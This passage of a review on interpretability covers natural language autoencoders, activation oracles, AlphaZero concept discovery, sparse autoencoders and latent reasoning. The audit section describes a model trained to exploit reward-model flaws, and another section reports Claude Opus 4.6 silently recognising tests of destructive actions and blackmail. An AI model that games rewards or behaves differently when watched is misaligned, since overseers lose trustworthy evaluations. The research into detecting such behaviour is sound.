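Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence for this when they deleted individual claims from the explanations. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction most, but deleting false claims related to the passage did more harm than deleting unrelated ones, so some false claims apparently carry useful information. These differences were too noisy to identify which claims were true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

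The researchers found that claims about a passage's general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and that claims which recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They recommend looking for themes in the explanations and confirming any finding with another method. However, they could establish these patterns only for claims about the input, which they could check against the text. The patterns may not hold for claims about a model's plans or beliefs, and a false claim can also recur if the verbalizer makes the same mistake consistently.

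### Using explanations to audit a model

Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports results from an audit in which the experimenters knew the correct answer but the auditor did not. The researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed flaws in a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned from invented documents that reward models score such recipes higher. The auditor, another language model, had to discover the motive behind this and dozens of other odd habits.

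Without access to the training data, auditors succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time without them, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAEs found features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the motive that connected them.

This is an advantage over SAEs, though auditors with NLAs still failed at least 85% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that NLAs raised the success rate when auditors could search all the training data. NLAs didn't help when auditors could search only the pretraining data, because auditors then easily found the invented documents without them. An NLA trained on a later layer described individual habits but not the motive.

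It's also unclear where the motive in the NLA's output came from. The verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so it had already learned about the supposed flaws. It may have decoded the motive from the activation, or it may have decoded only a habit and added the motive from what it had already learned. Either would help an auditor, but only the first would show that the activation represented the motive.

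Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized it was being tested, even when it didn't write this down. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, they found such signs in 16% of cases, although the model never mentioned being tested. They couldn't check each case, so they tested whether the measure changed as expected. It rose in all six evaluations where they added a vector associated with being tested, and fell or stayed the same in all eleven where they made the prompts more realistic.

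The results suggest that the measure tracks something real, but it misses cases. In a test involving blackmail, suspicion appeared less often in the NLA's explanations than in the model's own writing. One reason is that the researchers checked only 50 tokens from each long response. But even the explanations for tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. So a concept missing from an explanation may still be present in the activation.

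### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues describe a model trained to help users guess the word "tree" without ever writing it. The oracle could identify both the goal and the secret word from the model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues found that adding more varied training tasks improved the oracles.

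An activation oracle, like the reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined, may learn to answer as a person would instead of reading what the model represents. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes one way this can happen, called text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activation and answers from that text. For example, if we ask whether the model represents a user as angry, the oracle might recover a complaint about a refund and infer anger from it, even if the model never represented anger.

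One check is to give a language model the same question and the original text, but not the activations. If it answers just as well, the oracle's success is weak evidence about what the model being studied represents. This check works like Garg's floor for probes. NLAs face the same difficulty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on their tests of whether explanations contain known information.

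The wording of a question can also affect the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own activation oracles, simple rewordings changed the scores by about 10%. When they asked an oracle why a model had given a particular answer to a request about bypassing electronic locks, it confidently replied with an unrelated story about memorable brand names. An NLA also invents details, but its fixed prompt contains no hint of what the researcher hopes to find.

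*Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes using better training conversations, along with activations from several layers and token positions. According to the paper, the largest improvements will probably come from better training tasks that don't require labels. Such tasks might also help with unfamiliar concepts, but a researcher would still need to know what to ask.

### How much can a model put into words?

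A language model may be unable to express some of the information in an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently. Researchers may be able to detect the trigger in the activations even if the model can't describe it.

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which measures how much of an activation the model is ready to put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Moving an activation along that direction makes the model more likely to write the token, immediately or later.

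To find these directions, they calculate how a small change to the activation h at one layer affects the final layer's activation at the same position and later ones. They average this effect over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying J by the matrix that converts final activations into token scores gives one direction per token. Averaging across prompts is meant to separate the model's general tendency to write a word from the effects of any one prompt.

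The researchers define the verbalizable part of an activation as its closest approximation by a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. This part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations. They also obtained vectors for individual concepts by asking the model to talk about each one. The verbalizable part typically accounted for only 6 to 7% of a concept vector's variance.

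This small part had a large effect on what the model reported. In one experiment, the model was prompted to think of a sport and would have answered "soccer". When the researchers swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", it answered "rugby". They made similar swaps with concept vectors, using either the verbalizable part of the vectors or the remainder, at equal strength. The new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials with the verbalizable part and 5% with the remainder.

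The model also uses information outside its verbalizable representations. In another experiment, it read a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When the researchers asked it to predict that word, it chose an adjective, but the lens didn't show "adjective" anywhere in the passage. When they asked for the part of speech instead, "adjective" appeared at three positions. So the model could follow a grammatical rule without being ready to name it. Anthropic also reports that Claude still interacted normally without access to its verbalizable representations, but lost its more advanced reasoning abilities.

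These results don't mean that 90% of a model's concepts have no human name. "Adjective" is an ordinary grammatical term, and the basic lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. The percentage also depends on how many directions the researchers allow. The vocabulary has more tokens than the activation has dimensions, so with no limit, the directions might be able to rebuild the whole activation. As with CKA and SAEs, a share of variance doesn't measure the number of concepts in it.

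NLAs explain 60 to 80% of the variance using text, far more than the 10% limit would suggest. One likely reason is that the reconstructor is itself a language model and can fill in much of what the text leaves out. From the words "a French recipe", it can compute many of the features that French recipes usually produce, including ones that nobody has named. An NLA can therefore rebuild an unfamiliar concept accurately without describing it to a human reader.

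### Coining new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose new words for concepts that people and models don't share. Their example is a neuron that researchers named the "sentiment neuron" because its activity tracked fairly well whether a review was positive or negative. Calling its concept "sentiment" encourages people to assume it works like the human concept. A separate name, such as "sentiment-M" with M for machine, would remind them that it may differ.

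Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe any new concept by combining existing words, but argue that a new word is still useful because a long description is hard to use in conversation or combine with other ideas. Having the word "house", for instance, makes it easy to form "houseboat". They also acknowledge that naming a concept doesn't mean understanding it. A new word is therefore mainly a convenience and a way to avoid mistaking the concept for a familiar one.

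They also suggest teaching a language model a new word by adding it to the vocabulary and training only its vector. The training data contain requests that use the word, each with a response to prefer and a response to avoid. One new word stood for varied answers. An ordinary Gemma model asked to guess a number from 1 to 9 nearly always chose 5 or 7, and the new word made its guesses much more varied.

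To learn about a concept from the model, researchers had Gemma score its own responses and trained a word on the differences between the best and worst. Requests for "extremely good" responses using this word produced enthusiastic, richly worded text, while requests for "extremely not good" ones could produce refusals. But Gemma gave the "good" responses an average score of 3.8 out of 5 and the "not good" ones 3.2, so the word only modestly captured what Gemma rates highly.

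Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, asked models to explain such words. They taught Gemma-3-4B new words for seven kinds of response, such as short, flattering or deliberately wrong ones. They then asked the model for synonyms and descriptions of each word, and put these into requests in place of the word. They measured how far each replacement moved the responses from the model's normal behaviour towards the training examples:

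(score with the replacement − normal score) / (training score − normal score)

The new words closed 92% of this gap on average. Descriptions based on the model's answers to twelve questions closed 83%, and the best single-word synonym for each concept closed 39% on average.

Some synonyms made little sense to people. For a word that meant "single-sentence", Gemma suggested "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the length of the training examples. The same phrase cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median response from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. They are direct evidence that a familiar word can affect models in ways people wouldn't expect from its meaning.

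Some of these synonyms may reflect the word that each new word's vector started from as much as the concept that the new word learned. The researchers started the "short" word from the vector for "accurate", and Gemma's suggested synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. For responses that often use "like", they started the new word from the vector for "single", and the suggestions included "solitary" and "lone". Those two synonyms had almost no effect on how often the model wrote "like", which fits this explanation.

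A description can also score well for the wrong reason. The one for deliberately wrong answers closed 127% of the gap, meaning it made Gemma's answers even more wrong than the training examples. But its instructions were to give random words or strings of characters and to avoid complete sentences. Such answers are probably quite unlike the training examples, but the test measured only how wrong they were.

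Another new word came closer to a concept without an ordinary name. Hewitt and colleagues trained it on answers that a stronger Gemini model rated more probable than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with this word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples. People can state the rule behind the word, but they would struggle to judge which answers satisfy it. The word lets them request these answers without teaching them what the answers have in common. To learn that, people may need to study examples, as the grandmasters who learned concepts from AlphaZero did.

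## Tests on concepts people had not named, in chess, biology and images

AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, so it can't have picked up human concepts by imitating people. It also plays better than any person, so some of the chess concepts it uses may be new to people. Researchers can test for such concepts without naming them, because an idea can help win games, or a pattern in a protein can make the protein more stable, whether or not it has a name.

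### Human concepts in a self-taught player

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result. The search uses these outputs to explore how the game might continue before AlphaZero chooses its move.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether AlphaZero's network represents concepts that chess players already use. They wrote programs to compute 116 concepts, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They also used the components of the score that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, gives a position. For each concept, they trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games. They repeated this for every layer of the network and for versions saved during its million training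 steps.

For many concepts, the probes did poorly at every layer until about 32,000 training steps. After that, accuracy rose quickly over the early layers and levelled off at around the tenth of 20. Baseline probes on the raw input and on the untrained network scored low for these concepts, so most of the later accuracy came from what AlphaZero had learned. This is good evidence that a network can arrive at human concepts without human examples, as Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis would predict. It doesn't show that AlphaZero uses these concepts to choose moves, because the method detects only correlations, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge.

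As AlphaZero improved, Stockfish's score for threats became easier for linear probes to read from the network, and then harder again. Stockfish's score for material, meaning the value of the pieces on the board, became harder to read from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. AlphaZero may have replaced these human formulas with better ones, or it may have kept the same information in a form that a linear probe can't read.

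The largest errors of the probe for Stockfish's total score point more clearly to a difference between that score and the variable AlphaZero uses instead. In twelve positions, the probe rated White's chances far higher than Stockfish did, and in all twelve Black's queen could be taken. Presumably AlphaZero's network had already allowed for the capture, whereas Stockfish's formula scored the board as it stood.

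McGrath and colleagues suggest that the layers after the tenth either choose moves or compute concepts that the researchers didn't list, but their probes can't distinguish these possibilities. They also trained the probes on positions from human games, where concepts peculiar to AlphaZero may rarely matter.

### From a preferred line of play to a vector

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that were not on any list. Suppose AlphaZero's search explores two ways to continue from a position and clearly prefers one. They assume that some concept explains the preference, and that the activations along the preferred line extend further in the concept's direction than those along the rejected line. To find the direction, they solve

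minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations at step t of the preferred and rejected lines, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping this sum small sets most entries to zero, so v uses few neurons. If a plan is meant to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck on an answer that is only the best among those nearby.

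Taken literally, v = 0 satisfies every constraint and has the smallest possible sum, so a working version presumably requires a positive difference between the lines. Suppose that this difference must be at least 1 in a made-up layer with two neurons. If the preferred activation exceeds the rejected one by (2, 1) at the first step and by (2, −1) at the second, the constraints are

2v₁ + v₂ ≥ 1 and 2v₁ − v₂ ≥ 1

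Adding the inequalities gives v₁ ≥ 0.5, so the best solution is (0.5, 0). The method keeps the first neuron, which is more active on the preferred line at both steps, and drops the second, which is more active on a different line each time.

The layers that Schut and colleagues searched have 16,384 neurons, but comparing one preferred line of play with one rejected line gives at most ten or so constraints. A huge number of vectors satisfy so few constraints, and many reflect accidental features of a single position. The researchers therefore compared the preferred line with several rejected lines that branched off at different points. This rules out more vectors, but still gives at most a few dozen constraints per starting position.

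They took positions from 1,308 games that AlphaZero played against itself and kept 3,974 in which the final network and an earlier, clearly weaker version preferred different moves. In those positions, the final network's choice was probably based on a concept it had learned late in training.

Before searching for new concepts, they tested the method on labelled ones. Vectors for the presence of a particular piece ranked 99% of new pairs of positions correctly, compared with 92% for strategic themes such as knight outposts and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. Adding a theme's vector to the activations could help AlphaZero's network solve more puzzles on that theme, so the network evidently uses at least some of these vectors. They did this only with known themes, and the new concepts had to pass different tests.

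### Teachable and new

The first filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. For each vector, Schut and colleagues collected positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line satisfied the constraints. They then chose a student network, the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to reproduce the final version's move probabilities on some of the positions and tested it on the rest.

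Students improved much more on a concept when they trained on its positions than when they trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The random positions were a control, because any lesson from a stronger player might help. Filtering the vectors by this comparison removed 97.6% of them.

The second filter is meant to remove concepts that people already have. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network. From each set of activations they computed an ordered list of directions that best account for its variation. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the first k directions of each list:

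novelty = error with k human-game directions − error with k AlphaZero-game directions

They kept a vector only if this number was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors. Fewer than 2% of the original vectors passed both filters.

The novelty filter is the weaker of the two. It compares games rather than players' knowledge, so an idea that every grandmaster understands but rarely gets to use could count as new. The researchers also derived the vectors from AlphaZero's games, so directions from those games might fit them slightly better for that reason alone. As further evidence of new concepts, they report that activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions in one layer and those from human games 7,857. But the number of dimensions is a poor guide to the number of concepts if a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions.

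### Four grandmasters

Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave took part in the human test. Each player studied three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first tried the puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's written comments gave the wrong reason for it.

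Schut and colleagues report the scores by number rather than name. The counts in brackets follow from the percentages and the number of puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together, the four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 after it. The first grandmaster accounted for nearly half of the gain, while the fourth solved just one more puzzle than before. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved by chance one time in 16. In a summary of the published paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) call the study preliminary and a proof of concept, which seems right.

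The lack of a control group is a more serious problem than the small number of players. The players solved different puzzles before and after the lesson, and the researchers acknowledge that difficulty varied. Even if the puzzles were equally hard, the players may have learned AlphaZero's general style, such as its preference for space over material, instead of the particular concepts. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions, as some of the student networks did. Kramnik had analysed AlphaZero's play for McGrath and colleagues' paper, which he co-wrote, so at least one participant already knew that style well.

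The score measures agreement with AlphaZero, which is not quite the same as playing well. A player could lose a point for a move that was just as good, because the researchers did not require AlphaZero's choice to be clearly better than the alternatives. That requirement would have favoured short tactical puzzles over strategic ones. In one drawn position, AlphaZero played a move that forced the draw at once. The grandmaster objected that other moves carried no risk and gave the opponent a chance to go wrong. This idea of practical chances may be a human concept that AlphaZero lacks, because training against an equally strong opponent gave it little incentive to develop it.

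The method looks for a single direction per concept, so it may miss concepts that the network represents nonlinearly, as Schut and colleagues accept. It also favours vectors with few non-zero entries, and therefore concepts stored in few neurons, although a network may spread a concept over many. The grandmasters saw only concepts that a network could learn from a few examples. The 97.6% that failed this test probably include a lot of noise, but they may also include real concepts that are harder to teach. We therefore can't infer from the study what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

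### What the new concepts look like

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) includes a puzzle in which White's strongest pieces stand near a weakened Black king. Most players would press the attack with a rook capture, but AlphaZero withdraws its queen to begin moving its pieces to the other side of the board. The plan is slow and gives Black time to respond, but in AlphaZero's evaluation it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as piece manoeuvres that span the board, and say that these concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them.

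Another concept combined improving one's own pieces, restricting the opponent's and exploiting tactical weaknesses. The grandmaster who studied it found AlphaZero's plan in none of the four puzzles before the lesson and in two of four afterwards. In one line, White provokes a pawn move that weakens the Black king's position, which later lets White give up the queen for two lesser pieces. Players already know both techniques, and the new part seems to be when and why to combine them.

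Schut and colleagues tried to describe the new concepts by measuring which human-labelled concepts tend to occur in the same positions. One new concept was linked to gaining space and recapturing pieces. But their map includes 29% of all possible links between concepts, so a single link is weak evidence of what a concept means. Comments from grandmasters were more informative. The grandmasters called some moves new or unnatural, but could usually explain their purpose after seeing AlphaZero's analysis. One described a quiet defensive move as strong but still within a human perspective.

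These concepts therefore seem to be mostly unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas, which Schut and colleagues count as machine knowledge. The filters and the choice of participants may partly explain why the concepts are mostly of this kind. Even a world champion would find it hard to learn a concept from four examples if it had no connection to existing chess ideas.

### Labelled and unlabelled features in images

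Sparse autoencoders don't need preferred and rejected choices, so researchers can apply them to models that don't play games. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Stevens, Beattie and colleagues tested them on DINOv3, an image model trained without labels. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 features each on DINOv3's activations for small patches of ordinary photographs. They used a separate collection of labelled scenes to find, for each of 150 kinds of object, the single feature that best detected it.

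They scored each match by average precision, which is 1 if a feature ranks every patch containing the object above every patch without it. A class counted as covered if its best feature scored at least 0.3:

| Method | Reconstruction error | Average precision | Classes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering (k-means) | 0.62 | 0.03 | 3% |
| Principal components | 0.35 | 0.09 | 8% |
| Standard SAE | 0.46 | 0.31 | 42% |
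| Matryoshka SAE | 0.70 | 0.32 | 45% |

Principal components, the directions of greatest variation, gave the most accurate reconstruction but covered few classes, while the Matryoshka SAE had the largest error and covered the most. A Matryoshka SAE has to rebuild each activation several times, first with only the first few features and then with progressively more. This encourages the early features to represent broad concepts and is meant to reduce feature splitting. The comparison is further evidence that reconstruction accuracy is a poor measure of whether features correspond to concepts, at least human ones.

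Stevens and colleagues then trained a dictionary on 56,300 photographs of fish and tested it on 4,600 others with labelled body parts. Nine of the ten parts, which included the head, eye and dorsal fin, had a feature that scored at least 0.3, and the average was 0.61. The dictionary detected common parts more reliably than rare ones, as expected from an objective that favours common concepts.

All these matches are to concepts people already had, and Stevens and colleagues say that they tested an instrument and did not make a biological discovery. Even if each of the 150 objects had its own feature, more than 16,200 of the 16,384 features would have no label in the test. Some of these may represent unlabelled parts of familiar objects, some may be useless, and others could represent visual patterns biologists would want to know about. The scores don't distinguish between these possibilities.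 Stevens and colleagues found the early features in a Matryoshka dictionary more interesting to browse, though they describe this as an anecdotal impression.

### Incomplete labels in biology

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and a protein language model learns from the amino acid sequences of many proteins. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, gives evidence that these models also learn information about shape. In one analysis, up to 63% of a model's strong attention links connected amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. The review also describes work that used sparse autoencoders to extract 2,309 features from ESM-2, a widely used protein model.

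Biologists can compare such features with databases of known protein functions, but these are incomplete. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, by 2025 one major database listed only about 350 motifs, which are sequence patterns shared by protein regions with the same function. Identifying a motif by experiment is laborious because researchers must first locate the regions that share a function and then align them. A feature that matches none of the listed motifs may be noise or a motif that nobody has catalogued.

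A familiar concept can also be missing from the labels of particular proteins, so a database alone may not distinguish a good feature from a mediocre one. Suppose that a feature is active in 100 proteins, and a database lists 60 of them as binding zinc. The feature's precision as a zinc-binding detector appears to be 60%. If laboratory tests then show that 36 of the other 40 also bind zinc, its precision is actually 96%, and most of its apparent errors were gaps in the database.

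*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* examines features in a model that had learned to predict the temperature at which nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, lose their shape. Some features associated with high temperatures matched known causes of stability, such as disulfide bonds, chemical links that help hold a protein together. Others pointed to amino acids that nobody had previously identified as stabilizing. The paper calls these candidates, and says that interpreting each feature still depends heavily on experts examining it by hand. It suggests that interactive tools such as InterPLM, which displays the features of protein models, could speed this up.

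### Checking a concept that has no name

Researchers can test the nanobody candidates without knowing what to call them. They could replace one of the amino acids that activate a feature, make the altered protein, and measure the temperature at which it loses its shape. If that temperature falls more than it does after similar changes elsewhere in the protein, the feature marks something that matters for stability. The experiment may also help explain the feature.

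The new measurements are necessary because a large dictionary will contain some strong correlations by chance. If 4,000 features were unrelated to protein stability, about 200 would still be associated with it at the usual 5% significance level. Testing the selected features on new proteins protects against this, as long as the researcher chooses the features and predicts the direction of the effect beforehand.

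In chess, the result of a game can serve the same purpose as the measured temperature. Schut and colleagues already used results to check their puzzles, keeping a position only if AlphaZero's estimate of the outcome agreed with the results of games it played against itself from there. This agreement is evidence that AlphaZero judged the position correctly, but it doesn't test whether the concept helps anyone play the position.

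A direct test would train two copies of the same student network, one on positions that illustrate the concept and the other on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The two copies could then play each other many times from new positions where the concept applies. If the copy trained on the concept won more often, its training would have taught it something useful. No one would have to describe the concept or decide whether a particular move was correct. People could take a similar test by playing out the positions against a chess program, though a handful of grandmasters could hardly play enough games to reveal a small improvement.

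A student could pass such tests without learning the concept AlphaZero uses, by learning a simpler rule that works in most of the same positions, just as a probe for cars may respond to roads. Researchers could look for positions where the simpler rule leads to a different move from AlphaZero's, but they would first have to guess the rule. They could also add the concept's vector to AlphaZero's activations, as they did for the known strategic themes, and see whether its moves change as expected in positions not used to find the vector.

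## Models that reason in vectors instead of text

AlphaZero doesn't write reasons for its moves, so researchers had to look for its concepts in its activations. Language models that write a chain of thought are easier to check, because people can compare the activations with the text. Latent reasoning replaces some or all of that text with vectors. Researchers have looked for recognizable steps in these vectors, mostly in small models that learned from written solutions.

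### Two ways to reason without writing

A latent reasoning model can use the final layer's activation as its next input, instead of choosing a token and feeding that token's vector back in. The activation could in principle record several candidate results at once, rather than the single result a token can record.

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) examines two methods of this kind, Coconut and CODI. In both, a marker after the question starts the latent reasoning, the model feeds back a fixed number of vectors (six in these experiments), and a second marker returns it to text for the answer. Coconut's training starts with written reasoning steps and replaces them one at a time with vectors. A CODI model learns alongside a model that reasons in text, and training pushes one of its activations to match the other model's. CODI also passes each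 vector through a small trained network before feeding it back.

A looped transformer instead repeats some of its layers before it chooses a token. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a model with four layers, in which the second and third run three times:

1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

Each token then gets eight layers of processing. The model still writes a token after every pass, and people can still read its chain of thought, but more of the computation happens between tokens.

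Feeding vectors back can add far more hidden computation than a few loops do. GPT-2 small, one of the models in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's experiments, has 12 layers. Feeding back six vectors adds six passes to the first, so a Coconut version can compute through 84 layers in a row without writing any text.

### Reading a vector as its nearest words

A language model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of its final activation with that token's vector, and the tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to come next. In vocabulary projection, researchers do the same calculation on a latent vector, even though the model doesn't write a token at that step, and list the highest-scoring tokens.

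In one of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's examples, Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 minutes to solve a sudoku, and the model must work out how long 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus take. The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In a Coconut model, 30, 40 and 70 each came first in the list for some vector, in that order. The numbers 3 and 10 were near the top of the list just before 30 came first, and 5 and 8 were near the top just before 40 did.

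The method lists the ten nearest tokens for any vector, even one for something that no token expresses, so a reader might see a chain of thought in tokens that only happen to resemble one. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore wrote a program that works backwards from the answer through the known solution. It counts the solution as found only if every number is among the ten nearest tokens at some position, and the numbers in each calculation appear before its result.

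The researchers trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-1B on arithmetic word problems. The program found a correct solution for 65 to 93% of the problems that the models answered correctly, and for 24 to 36% of those they got wrong. These figures count numbers in the question as found, even if they don't appear in any vector. When those numbers also had to appear in a vector, the rate for correctly answered problems fell from 93% to 65% for Coconut on GPT-2, and to between 8 and 17% for the other three models. For most of the models, then, the vectors contained the intermediate results but not the whole calculation.

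As a baseline, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for solutions to five other problems with the same number of steps. They found at least one only 2 to 8% of the time. This baseline is fairly easy to beat, since the correct solution uses numbers from the question, which rarely appear in the other problems. A stricter baseline would use wrong calculations with the same numbers, such as 3 × 5 = 15 and 10 × 8 = 80.

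A second method works without a known solution. It takes the highest-ranked whole number at each vector, lists the calculations that could have produced it, and tests them by changing the question. If the 30 in Carmen's problem comes from 10 × 3, changing 10 minutes to 12 should change the 30 to 36. With Coconut on GPT-2, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a complete solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such tests, and for 67% when it had to pass all three. They found complete solutions much less often for wrong answers, so a missing solution could be a sign that the answer is wrong.

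This is better evidence than a list of nearby words, because the decoded numbers change as the proposed calculation predicts. But Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that the model uses those numbers to reach its answer. They also tested the method on only 460 problems, which could not contain repeated numbers or numbers longer than one token.

### Vectors that the model barely needs

The same models also learned two logic tasks, in which they used a list of statements such as "every cat is a mammal" to decide whether something belongs to a category. To see how many vectors the models needed, Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the latent reasoning short by inserting its end marker early. The models rarely needed any vectors to reach their final answer, while models that reasoned in text needed 47 to 98% of their written steps.

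Coconut had still done better than ordinary models on one of these tasks. To find out why, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer immediately, reason in text or reason in vectors. On the logic tasks, Coconut was equally accurate with and without its vectors, and CODI's accuracy differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. So Coconut's earlier advantage probably came from its training rather than from the extra computation done with the vectors.

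This undermines a well-known interpretation of Coconut. Its designers found that early vectors gave some probability to several branches of a logic problem, and later vectors favoured the branches leading to the answer. They took this as evidence of breadth-first search, which explores all branches one level at a time.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, looked for the same pattern in models that couldn't be searching in this way. One control followed Coconut's training schedule but received the same learned vectors for every question instead of its own activations, and it still showed the pattern. Another fed its activations back but was trained with Coconut's stages mixed up, and its pattern was reversed. So the pattern seems to depend more on the training schedule than on feeding activations back.

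Aswal and colleagues also measured accuracy after removing the latent steps from models based on GPT-2 small:

| Model | Logic | Logic, steps removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Same vectors for every question | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

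Coconut and CODI clearly rely on their vectors for arithmetic, but Coconut's drop probably overstates how much it does. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's tests, a GPT-2 model trained to answer immediately got 16.8% of similar problems right, about twice Coconut's score without its vectors, so some of Coconut's loss probably comes from a format it was no longer used to. The model with mixed stages did better without its vectors, possibly because it went back to writing out steps, as in some of its training problems. Its score of 39.1% is close to the 41.9% that Aswal and colleagues report for a model that reasons in text.

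The control in the third row never feeds an activation back, yet its activations, decoded by vocabulary projection, matched the intermediate results in the written solutions more often than CODI's did. The control was much less accurate than CODI, and removing its latent steps lowered its accuracy by only 5 points. How often researchers can decode intermediate results is therefore a poor guide to how much the model depends on them. Probing studies found the same mismatch in other models.

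Other interventions confirmed that the vectors matter in arithmetic. Aswal and colleagues ran a model on one problem while inserting all the latent vectors from another. With Coconut and CODI, this moved the output strongly towards the other problem's answer in arithmetic, but not on the logic task. They also found a small set of directions to which the arithmetic answers were especially sensitive. Removing those directions reduced accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions made almost no difference.

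These experiments don't establish what the important directions represent. They may represent the numbers that Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded. One test would be to replace only the part of a vector that stands for 30 with the corresponding part for 36. If the model uses that number, its answer to Carmen's problem should change from 70 to 76.

### Linear maps and sparse dictionaries for latent steps

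Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, concluding that latent vectors are compressed but faithful encodings of the reasoning. They tested models with up to 8 billion parameters and trained a linear map to turn latent vectors into the activations that a model produces at the end of each written step. The mapped vectors' cosine similarity to those activations was 0.61 higher than that of the unmapped vectors. With vocabulary projection, the top token matched the written step 38% of the time.

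"Compressed" may be right, but "faithful" is too strong. The latent vector and the written step both depend on the same question, so a linear map could do well by recovering information about the question. A map trained on activations from the end of the question would give a floor, in Garg's sense, for judging the result.

Their own interventions also suggest that the vectors had limited influence. Removing all the vectors changed only 10.7% of the answers. Keeping only the first vector still changed 8.7%, which is weak support for their claim that early vectors are critical. Transplanting the vectors from one problem into another changed 2.5% of the answers, whereas transplanting written reasoning changed 95%. Small edits designed to favour a particular answer changed 21 to 24% of the answers, which shows that the vectors can steer the model but not that they normally do.

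Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dense States*, built a sparse dictionary into the reasoning process itself. They used a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a different vector from the one it receives. If h is the model's current activation and s is a list of feature strengths with at most 128 active entries, the next latent vector is

z = W_skip h + W_dec s + b

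Here W_skip, W_dec and b are learned. The first term captures what a linear rule can predict, and the features supply the rest. These features directly help produce the next step, whereas the features of an ordinary SAE only describe activations the model has already computed.

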